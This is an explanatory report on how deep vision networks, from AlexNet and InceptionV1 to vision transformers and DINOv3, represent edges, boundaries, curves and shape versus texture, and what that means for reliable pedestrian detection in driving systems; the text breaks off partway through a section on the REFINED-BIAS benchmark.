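# Do Deep Networks That Learn from Pixels Support Reliable Object Reasoning in Safety-Critical Systems?

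## How does a network get from pixels to a statement about an object?

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that identifies the objects in an image and where they are. For decades, engineers wrote rules by hand that turned pixel values into measurements they judged useful, such as outlines or corners, and a simple classifier sorted the results into categories. Deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training, displaced that practice after the 2012 ImageNet competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports an error rate of 16.4% for the winning network and 26.1% for the runner-up. Driver-assistance systems and driverless taxis now get much of their information about the road from later networks of this family, and an error there can injure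 someone. Knowing what such a network represents does not settle whether people can rely on a vehicle that depends on it.

### Pixels, weights and training

A computer represents a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and each means little on its own. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) use Samoyeds, a breed of white dog, to show why recognising objects from these numbers is difficult. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may differ at almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position on similar backgrounds may have nearly identical pixels. A useful intermediate description of the image has to change with the small details that separate the dog from the wolf, but stay much the same when the pose, light or background changes.

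Training finds such descriptions by repeated correction. The network's adjustable numbers, its weights, start out more or less random. Given a labelled photograph, the network computes a score for every category, and a formula called the objective function measures how far those scores are from the right answer. A procedure named backpropagation then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much the error E would rise or fall if each weight w changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

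w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat this over many small batches of images, in networks that may have hundreds of millions of weights, until the average error stops falling. They then score the network on a test set, images it did not train on, though these usually come from the same collection as the training images.

Training changes the weights near the input only to reduce the error at the output. Over many images, these weights settle into patterns that later layers can use, although the procedure doesn't specify features such as edges or wheels. LeCun and colleagues identify the key property of deep learning as the use of a general-purpose procedure to learn features from data, without engineers designing them.

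### Two ways to arrange the arithmetic

A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. For example, a filter three pixels wide might have the weights −1, 0 and +1. Over an even surface with brightness 20, 20, 20, the weighted sum is 0. Where a dark surface meets a light one, with brightness 20, 20, 200, the sum is 180, so the filter responds to a vertical edge. At the opposite edge, with brightness 200, 20, 20, the sum is −180, which the next operation, max(x, 0), turns into 0, so another filter has to detect that edge.

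Zeiler and Fergus's network turns pixels into category probabilities through eight layers. The first has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours and moving two pixels at a time. A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, so a pattern can shift slightly without changing the result. Four more convolutional layers apply filters to the outputs of the layer below, so each later filter draws on a larger area of the photograph. Two layers then combine the results from across the image, and a final layer converts them into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Training on 1.3 million labelled images took about 12 days on a single graphics card. The output changed little when Zeiler and Fergus shifted or resized test images, but it did change when they rotated them, except for objects that look the same from several angles.

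*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of these built-in assumptions. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector, or list of numbers, then adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position.

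Next, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's vector. The better one patch's query matches another's key, the more the second patch's value contributes to the first patch's new vector. After a dozen or more such layers, a classifier predicts the category from one extra vector that has gathered information from all the patches. Using patches instead of single pixels reduces computation, because attention compares every element with every other. With 196 patches there are about 38,000 pairs to compare, while single pixels would give about 2.5 billion.

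Every layer of a convolutional network has the two-dimensional neighbourhood of each pixel built in, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples and so needs more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. After a first stage of training on 303 million labelled images, their best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection.

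### Training with and without labels

Labels are expensive, and a label such as "dog" doesn't give the dog's location. Self-supervised training replaces the label with a task made from the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes one such method, in which two encoders receive differently altered versions of the same photograph and are trained to produce similar outputs, so that the representation stops depending on the alterations. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) reviews other methods, including some that hide parts of the image and train the network to reconstruct them, and others that match images with their captions, an approach between training with labels and training without them.

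Meta's DINOv3 is a large example, a vision transformer with nearly 7 billion weights (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). For its training data, Siméoni and colleagues used automatic clustering to select 1,689 million images from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, then added some smaller collections. One part of the training objective compares whole crops of an image, and another works patch by patch. The two parts conflicted as training went on. The network kept getting better at naming what an image showed, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which class. Unrelated patches were acquiring similar vectors. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this by adding a term to the objective that keeps the similarities among patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. Accuracy at naming can therefore rise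 while information about location, which matters for object reasoning, gets worse, and a test of naming alone would have missed the decline.

Training without labels still depends on human choices. Lao (2026) points out in *Position* that a photographer who centres an object, and a curator who keeps the picture, have already given the network information about what counts as an object. Image searches for "tiger" return mostly centred animals in standard poses, and cups tend to have their handles on the right. DINOv3's results partly support this point. In a shorter trial run with the same training method, replacing the raw image pool with the selected mixture raised accuracy on a test of plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%. Nobody frames the images from a camera mounted on a car, and the pedestrian who matters most may be half out of the picture.

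### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score it

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. An object detector produces a list of detections, each with a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector is usually built by adding extra layers on top of a network like those above.

Researchers check whether a box is in the right place by computing its intersection over union with the true box, which a person has drawn. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000, the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the score is 0.6. That passes a common threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.75. With a shift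 of 20 pixels, the score drops to 0.33, which fails both thresholds and counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with mean average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but tends to lower precision, so researchers average precision over the whole range of recall for each class, then average the results across classes. For COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, they also average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector built on DINOv3, with the underlying network frozen, scored 66.1 on COCO, which is not the percentage of objects it found.

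This averaging makes detectors easy to rank but hides much of what a driver would want to know. A detector that scores 90 on cars and 50 on pedestrians gets the same mean as one that scores 70 on both. A missed child five metres ahead counts as much as a missed pedestrian at the far end of the street. The score covers every confidence threshold, but a moving vehicle has to act on one. Scores on single photographs also can't show whether a miss would last one frame or three seconds.

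### The textbook picture

The standard explanation of how a network gets from pixels to a label such as "pedestrian" is a hierarchy. In LeCun and colleagues' version, the first layer detects edges at particular places and angles, the second finds small arrangements of edges, the third assembles these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Hacettepe University's *Lecture 1* reproduces a well-known drawing of this hierarchy from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The drawing shows pixels at the bottom, then edges, then corners and contours, then object parts, and at the top the words "car", "person" and "animal".

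If networks do work this way, it is encouraging for safety, because a system that recognises a pedestrian from the contours of a head and legs ought to cope with an unfamiliar coat or an unusual street. But this account of what the layers compute needs testing. The images in the textbook drawing come from Zeiler and Fergus, who describe a less tidy progression. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, but their examples for layer 3 are textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text. Dog faces and birds' legs appear in layer 4, and whole objects in layer 5. One layer-5 feature responded to a set of photographs that seemed to have nothing in common until the visualisation showed that the feature was tracking the grass in the background.

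Visualisation of this kind finds or reconstructs the image patterns that most excite a given unit, one of the network's many small detectors. It is easy to read too much into the resulting pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) cautions that they tend to emphasise the edges of the input image, which is a problem when people use them to show that networks detect edges.

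A probe tests what information can be read from a layer of a network. Researchers freeze the network and train a small, separate classifier on that layer's output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied this method to a 50-layer convolutional network. A probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong ImageNet category 99% of the time, and the error rate fell almost without interruption through the network, reaching 31% at the output of the last block. The later layers cannot add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, so the improvement comes from putting the existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A successful probe does not show whether the network itself uses the information that the probe reads.

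Researchers can address that gap with ablation, in which they remove a unit, a layer or a signal and measure how the output changes. A related test alters the image instead of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, and the network still answered "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the answer changed to "tennis ball". The original answer evidently depended on the face, which supports the idea of recognition by parts, at least for this image.

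### What object reasoning and reliability mean on a road

Suppose a child walks along a pavement, disappears behind a parked van and is about to step out in front of it. A driving system has to find the child by registering that something is there and where it is, and identify it as a person. It also has to keep track of her, so that it treats the child who emerges from behind the van as the same individual who went in, and infer that she may keep walking into the road. A system can have some of these four abilities without the others. A box labelled "pedestrian" covers only the first two, and much of the evidence about learned features concerns only identification.

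In a modular driving system, a detector produces boxes around objects, tracking code links the boxes from frame to frame, a predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path. An end-to-end driving network is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. It need not produce a list of objects, whereas a modular system produces one that engineers can at least check.

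"Reliable" also has more than one meaning. The simplest is a low error rate, but the harm from a given error rate depends on how the errors are spread over time. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that misses a visible pedestrian in one frame out of a thousand would have 108 misses in an hour with a pedestrian always in view. Isolated misses would do little harm because tracking code can bridge a one-frame gap, but 108 consecutive misses would last 3.6 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres.

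Reliability can also mean that performance falls only by a tolerable amount when conditions differ from the training data, such as at night, in snow, or in a country with different road signs. A test set from the same collection as the training images cannot measure this. Reliability can also mean that the system's confidence matches its accuracy, so that detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct about nine times in ten, and confidence drops when the lens is dirty or the sun is low. A detector that performs badly in fog but reports low confidence there gives the rest of the vehicle a signal to slow down, which a detector with a better average score but the same high confidence in all weather would not.

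## How do learned features encode edges and boundaries?

The textbook hierarchy starts with edges and builds objects from them. Researchers have checked its lower levels most closely in InceptionV1, a convolutional network published by a Google team in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduces a project to work out what single units in this network detect and how the weights between units make them detect it. The group sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, such as line detectors and fur detectors. They suspected that some families were real categories and others were only convenient groupings.

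### From edge filters to boundary units

Most first-layer units in InceptionV1 respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at a particular angle. The edge units resemble Gabor filters, in which bands of positive and negative weights run side by side and fade towards the rim. For vertical bands, the weight at position (x, y) is

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

where λ is the distance from one positive band to the next, σ sets how far the pattern extends, and φ slides the bands sideways. Adding π to φ reverses the sign of every weight. Convolutional networks learn such filters from photographs so regularly that Olah and colleagues treat the point as settled, although InceptionV1's versions are messier than most.

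The simpler filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 is enough to show why pairs of opposite sign are useful. Repeated over three rows and placed on a patch whose columns have brightness 10, 10 and 90, it gives 3 × 80 = 240. With the light side on the left instead, the total is −240, which rectification, the max(x, 0) step, sets to zero. A filter with the opposite signs gives 240 on that patch and zero on the first one. A unit in the next layer that adds the two outputs therefore receives 240 in both cases, because for any filter sum s

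max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0) = |s|

InceptionV1 learns Gabor filters that almost always come in pairs of opposite sign. Some second-layer units add up these pairs along with filters at similar angles, so they respond to an edge at roughly one angle, whichever side is darker, and tolerate small shifts in its position. Neuroscientists have long known of cells in the visual cortex that behave this way, which they call complex cells.

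About a quarter of the third-layer units respond most strongly to a single long line, and a few others respond to tiny curves or corners. Fourth-layer units respond to larger curves, small circles and triangles. The fifth layer has units that detect object boundaries and some crude detectors for very small heads.

An edge filter responds to changes in brightness, whether or not they mark an object boundary. A dark stripe beside a light one on a shirt can produce the same columns, 10, 10 and 90, and the same response of 240, so those nine pixels alone can't establish whether the two sides belong to one object. Conversely, where a coat of brightness 30 meets a wall of brightness 32, the filter gives 3 × (32 − 30) = 6, so a pedestrian's outline may leave hardly any edge. For its units to respond specifically to object boundaries, a network has to combine brightness with other cues.

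### Fine detail on one side, smoothness on the other

In many photographs the subject is sharp and the background is blurred, so the subject's outline separates fine detail from smooth areas. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes over short distances. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same project, describes 15 units in InceptionV1's fourth layer of a kind the researchers had not expected to find. These units respond when one side of their window has a high spatial frequency and the other side has a low one.

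"High-Low Frequency Detectors" reports three tests of units that respond to a border between fine and coarse patterns. The first started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of an image to raise one unit's output. Every resulting image had a fine pattern on one side only. The second collected the photographs that excited the unit most, which included a hummingbird's head feathers and the mesh of a microphone. The third used artificial images with a fine pattern beside a coarse one, and varied the angle of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

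The weights show how the units work. Their strongest inputs come from roughly two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture, in both cases almost regardless of the texture's angle. Write F for the output of the fine-texture group and C for that of the coarse-texture group. A unit that prefers detail on the left then computes something close to

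(F_left − F_right) + (C_right − C_left)

followed by rectification. Other members of the family use the same two groups in a rotated arrangement. The formula also explains why this cue helps with the striped shirt. The stripes are equally fine on both sides of any line inside the shirt, so both brackets come to about zero, whereas at the shirt's outline against a blurred street they do not.

These high-low frequency units still make mistakes as boundary detectors. They fire where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on a single music player, and at the text of a watermark. The fifth layer uses their output as evidence of boundaries. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections from the high-low frequency family, eight help detect boundaries. One of the eight responds to vertical boundaries by combining frequency changes with ordinary edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines.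 It responds in much the same way whichever side has the finer detail. Some of its connections are negative, so a change of texture across a region that should be continuous lowers its response.

The researchers found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. A 2019 preprint by Entezari and Bair, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, examines blur-sensitive units in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Entezari and Bair took their images from an experiment on macaque monkeys, which showed 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each (362 images) and at seven levels of blur, for a total of 2,534 images.

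Of the 256 distinct units in AlexNet's second layer, 28 passed a loose test for preferring moderate blur. Seven of these also passed a strict test, but only one of the seven responded to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. The test is poorly suited to finding such boundary units, because blurring the whole image raises the response to one half of the unit's window and lowers the response to the other half. Entezari and Bair therefore examined all 256 units by eye, using the ten patches that most excited each unit and the ten that most suppressed it, out of about 36 million patches from 50,000 photographs. They judged that 36 units responded mainly to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions and that 16 more did so secondarily, together about a fifth of the layer. They describe this classification as subjective, and other raters might well get different numbers.

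The cue is useful partly because photographers often keep the subject sharp and the background blurred. Entezari and Bair point out that collections such as ImageNet contain many such images of birds and insects. Neither study used images from a moving car, so it is uncertain how much the cue would contribute on a road.

### Outlines in AlexNet and in the monkey brain

Many neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual cortex, respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for the same behaviour in AlexNet. They presented the 362 shapes, without blur, to the network's 22,096 distinct units and compared the responses with recordings from 109 V4 neurons.

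Their yardstick was an existing model of V4 neurons, which multiplies two bell curves:

response ∝ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here c is the curvature of a piece of outline, a is its angular position around the centre of the shape, and the two values of μ are the unit's preferred values of c and a. Pospisil and colleagues fitted the model to each unit and correlated the model's predictions with the unit's responses.

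The best AlexNet unit's responses had a correlation of about 0.78 with the model, and the best V4 neuron's had 0.80. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes left 99% of the correlations below 0.07, so the model does not fit arbitrary responses. In an untrained copy of the network with random weights, only 14% of units exceeded 0.5, and none came near the top of the trained range. The network acquired this tuning through training on category labels, without being given any outlines. The comparison slightly favors AlexNet because its units have no noise. After a correction for noise in the recordings, the typical V4 neuron fitted the model better than the typical unit in any AlexNet layer.

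However, a good fit was weak evidence that a unit detects boundaries. Unit 113 in the second layer had a correlation of 0.78, one of the highest in the network. When the investigators moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall response stayed at 87% of the maximum, but the shapes it responded to most strongly were almost unrelated to those from before the shift. In photographs, it responded best to plain lines at one angle. Another second-layer unit with a good fit responded as well to the texture of a bedspread or chair cushion as to the outline of an object.

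Results from the middle layers were more convincing. Pospisil and colleagues examined the ten most V4-like units in each layer, and in the third through fifth layers, these units responded more often to parts of real outlines. One responded most to the lower border of light objects, especially dog paws, and another to upward points such as wolf ears and steeples. Units in deeper layers also tolerated shifts in position better, but only those in the fifth and later layers typically matched or exceeded the tolerance of the 39 V4 neurons used for comparison.

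The test shapes were all complete white figures on a black background. On a street, a parked car often covers part of a pedestrian, and the edge where the visible part of the pedestrian ends belongs to the car. Some V4 neurons respond less to such accidental contours, and Pospisil and colleagues list this weaker response among the properties that researchers have yet to look for in the network.

### Testing the curve detectors

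Calling a unit a "curve detector" is a claim about what it responds to, and the InceptionV1 group put most effort into testing that claim for ten units in the fifth layer. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves of varying angle, radius and colour. Each unit responded to curves near a particular angle, across a wide range of radii and regardless of colour. Some drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

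The results were less clear for photographs. Cammarata took one of the ten units and labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. Almost all the strong responses were to curves in the orientation the unit detects. But the unit fires in only about 11% of cases, and mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the patches that produced weak responses. The researchers therefore weighted responses by strength as well as frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and a closer analysis did reveal faint curves in many of the patches. Even so, 45% is a large remainder for one of the best-studied units in the network.

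The weights provide stronger evidence. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of the smaller curve units in the fourth layer to each of the larger ones in the fifth. Where the two prefer similar angles, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the larger unit adds up short pieces of curve tangent to that arc. Where they prefer opposing angles, the weights along the arc are negative. The researchers tested this reading by setting the weights of hundreds of units across five layers by hand, using a small program instead of training. Few explanations of a neural network have passed such a demanding test. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these artificial curve units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and angles, although they cope less well with varied colours and textures.

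The same drawings exposed a weakness that matters for a vehicle. Barely perceptible changes in a curve's angle or radius moved the unit's response by several standard deviations, so a genuine curve detector can give very different outputs for two curves that look identical to a person. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile, and they found the same problem in edge units as early as the second layer.

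### Units that respond to unrelated things

Other units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that researchers generated to activate it contain whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork, so the unit isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

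Olah and colleagues attribute some of this mixing of features to what they call superposition. InceptionV1 has one unit that detects cars fairly cleanly by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They think spreading features this way lets a network represent more features than it has units.

Two units can carry three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of their outputs, say (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. A later unit recovers a feature by multiplying the two outputs by the numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products and setting any negative sum to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three sums are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If the first two are present together, the result for each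 is only ½ instead of 1. Real layers have less interference because they have hundreds of units, but superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, still works best for features that rarely occur together. Cars and dogs may rarely appear together in ImageNet photographs, but they often do on streets.

Sceptics also object that researchers choose which units to write about and prefer the ones they can name. Researchers usually identify a unit by looking at the images that excite it most, which can mislead in either direction. Many of the top images for the hand-tested curve unit are clocks, so a hasty observer might have called it a clock detector. A unit one layer further on looks like another curve detector, but its images show that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues accept that such decisions can be subjective. Olah and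 colleagues say their evidence that the same features recur across networks is anecdotal.

### Separating the mixture with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a partial answer to both objections, because it extracts features from a whole layer at once and nobody chooses them for their names. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's output h, at one position in the image, as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero:

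z = max(W_e(h − b), 0),  ĥ = W_d z + b′

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b and b′ to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h, and the second penalises the total activity in z, so the autoencoder learns to represent each patch with a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction across many units of the original layer.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers, using outputs from ten positions in every ImageNet image. The earlier paper *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives unit 376 in the fifth layer as an example of an object boundary detector. Gorton describes it as a boundary unit that responds more strongly to fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same angle. The original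 label was correct but left out the preference for fur, which matters in a network that has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog.

Gorton's features also fill several gaps in the curve family, angles at which none of the ten curve units responded strongly. The autoencoder split one unit, which responds to curves at two very different angles, into three features: one for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. The third feature's peak response shrank while those of the other two grew, which supports the suspicion but also means that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton offers these cases as examples and does not claim to have shown that they are typical.

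Vision transformers have no sliding filters, yet *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve features in the second layer of one, each with its own preferred angle and together covering all angles. This suggests that curve detectors arise more from the images than from the convolutional design. Naming features is harder in transformers, however. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), the images or patches that most activate a feature reliably show what it detects only if the feature responds to something at that location, and many features in its experiments did not. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends treating each feature's interpretation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the feature inside the network and observing the effect on the output.

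More recent work suggests that a list of separate detectors may not be the right description. The angle of a curve varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a layer's outputs for curves at different angles trace a closed loop. Each single unit or ordinary autoencoder feature covers only part of that loop. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a method that lets one feature occupy several dimensions, and in InceptionV1 a single such feature covered the whole loop. The feature also explained why some curve units respond the same way every 180 degrees. These units respond to a component of it that varies as cos 2θ, which is equal at θ and θ + 180°. On this account, the layer represents every angle, and the gaps between the ten curve units came from the researchers' incomplete catalogue.

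### Whether the network uses its boundary information

Several methods with different weaknesses provide good evidence that these networks contain information about object boundaries, but the evidence that their answers depend on it is much weaker. Strong weights connect high-low frequency units to boundary units, which feed detectors of more complex shapes. However, the network assigns a category many layers later, and colour, texture and background also contribute to it. Pospisil and colleagues found that, in AlexNet's final layer, the units most similar to V4 neurons responded over eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best plain shape.

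Ablating the boundary units would be a more direct test, but the InceptionV1 study of high-low frequency detectors and the two AlexNet studies did not include it. A network could therefore encode a usable outline of a pedestrian in its middle layers but still base its label on the texture of the pedestrian's coat.

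## Do networks recognise objects by shape or by local detail?

Researchers can test whether a network labels an object by its outline or its surface by making images in which the two conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People still see a cat, but a standard convolutional network (CNN) labelled the image an elephant. This finding cast doubt on the textbook account that networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects. Researchers have argued ever since about how to interpret the result.

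### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in 16 categories in which shape and texture conflicted. On each trial, participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

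Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network and common baseline, chose it 22.1% of the time. Of the other three networks, VGG-16 chose it 17.2% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, has the well-studied curve and boundary units, so a network can have such units and still usually answer by texture in this test.

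The same study also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on both. That result is harder to interpret because the networks had trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make the conflict images because it keeps more of the look of a photograph, which helps avoid this problem.

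A network might neglect shape because classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require it. A BagNet adds up evidence from small squares of an image without using the relations between distant squares. With squares only 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

### Pieces of contour

Besides texture and overall shape, networks could use local shape, such as the point of a wolf's ear. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested a network on silhouettes filled with the surfaces of other objects. Shape seemed to play some role in its labels for man-made objects and little or none for animals. Networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, though they classified some plain silhouettes correctly.

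*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, reports follow-up experiments. The researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled the positions of the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead altered the contour locally and left the overall shape intact, people had no difficulty with the figures, but the networks could no longer classify them.

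Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks use relations between nearby edges but have no access to global shape, or how the parts of an object fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this hypothesis further in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*. Relying on local detail could help a network recognise a partly hidden pedestrian when only a shoe or an elbow is visible. But such a network may also give the same label to the same parts when they are arranged in a way that no human body could be.

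### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The usual summary of a cue-conflict test is a single number:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of images a network labels by their shape and N_texture the number it labels by their texture. Suppose that, of 1,280 images, a network answers 200 by shape, 600 by texture and 480 by neither. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600) = 0.25, and the 480 failures vanish from the score. A much worse network that answers 20 by shape, 60 by texture and 1,200 by neither also gets 0.25. The score can also rise without any gain in recognising shapes. If the first network's texture answers fell from 600 to 200 and its shape answers stayed at 200, its shape bias would double to 0.5.

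Failures are common. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks, and reported the share of failures separately. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained networks on the same images and let them choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, only 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so roughly three-quarters matched neither. Restricting the networks to the 16 test categories raised the figures to 20% for shape and 30% for texture, partly because a network's second or third choice could then count as its answer.

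Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the images as well as the score. The texture source often brings colour and pieces of contour, so an image with a "clock" texture may contain recognisable bits of clocks. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture category occupies far more of the picture than the shape category does. Human participants responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged those who were unsure towards shape.

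In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on a version of the conflict images with the texture masked out of the background. Shape-bias scores rose substantially, even though the networks and the object outlines had not changed. Standard networks therefore score low partly because of how much of each picture the texture covers.

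### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of words.

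| Percentage of original accuracy kept | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
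| CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, but only 28% when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues infer that it relies mainly on local shape, and they reject the claim that convolutional networks have an inherent texture bias. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the larger pieces were about 75 pixels across and the smaller ones about 37. Most of the evidence this network needed evidently fitted inside the larger pieces but not the smaller ones, which agrees well with Baker and colleagues' results on scrambled silhouettes.

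The comparison with texture is less secure because the removals were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured them on a sample of ImageNet photographs and found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 36-piece shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that kept 80% of its accuracy after losing half of its texture information might still depend heavily on the remaining half. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could impair recognition for other reasons.

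Training has a clearer effect. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the one trained with a modern recipe, which alters the training images more strongly and runs for longer, kept more than twice as much accuracy after the 36-piece shuffle. The subject of the images also matters. The same architecture relied more on texture when trained to classify aerial photographs, and more on colour for most of the medical images.

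### A test without a conflict

Kim and colleagues instead tried to repair both the images and the score. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each category has 300 images, processed to show one cue as purely as possible. In a study, 88 participants agreed on the labels far more often than they did for the older images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement on texture rose from 0.29 to 0.80.

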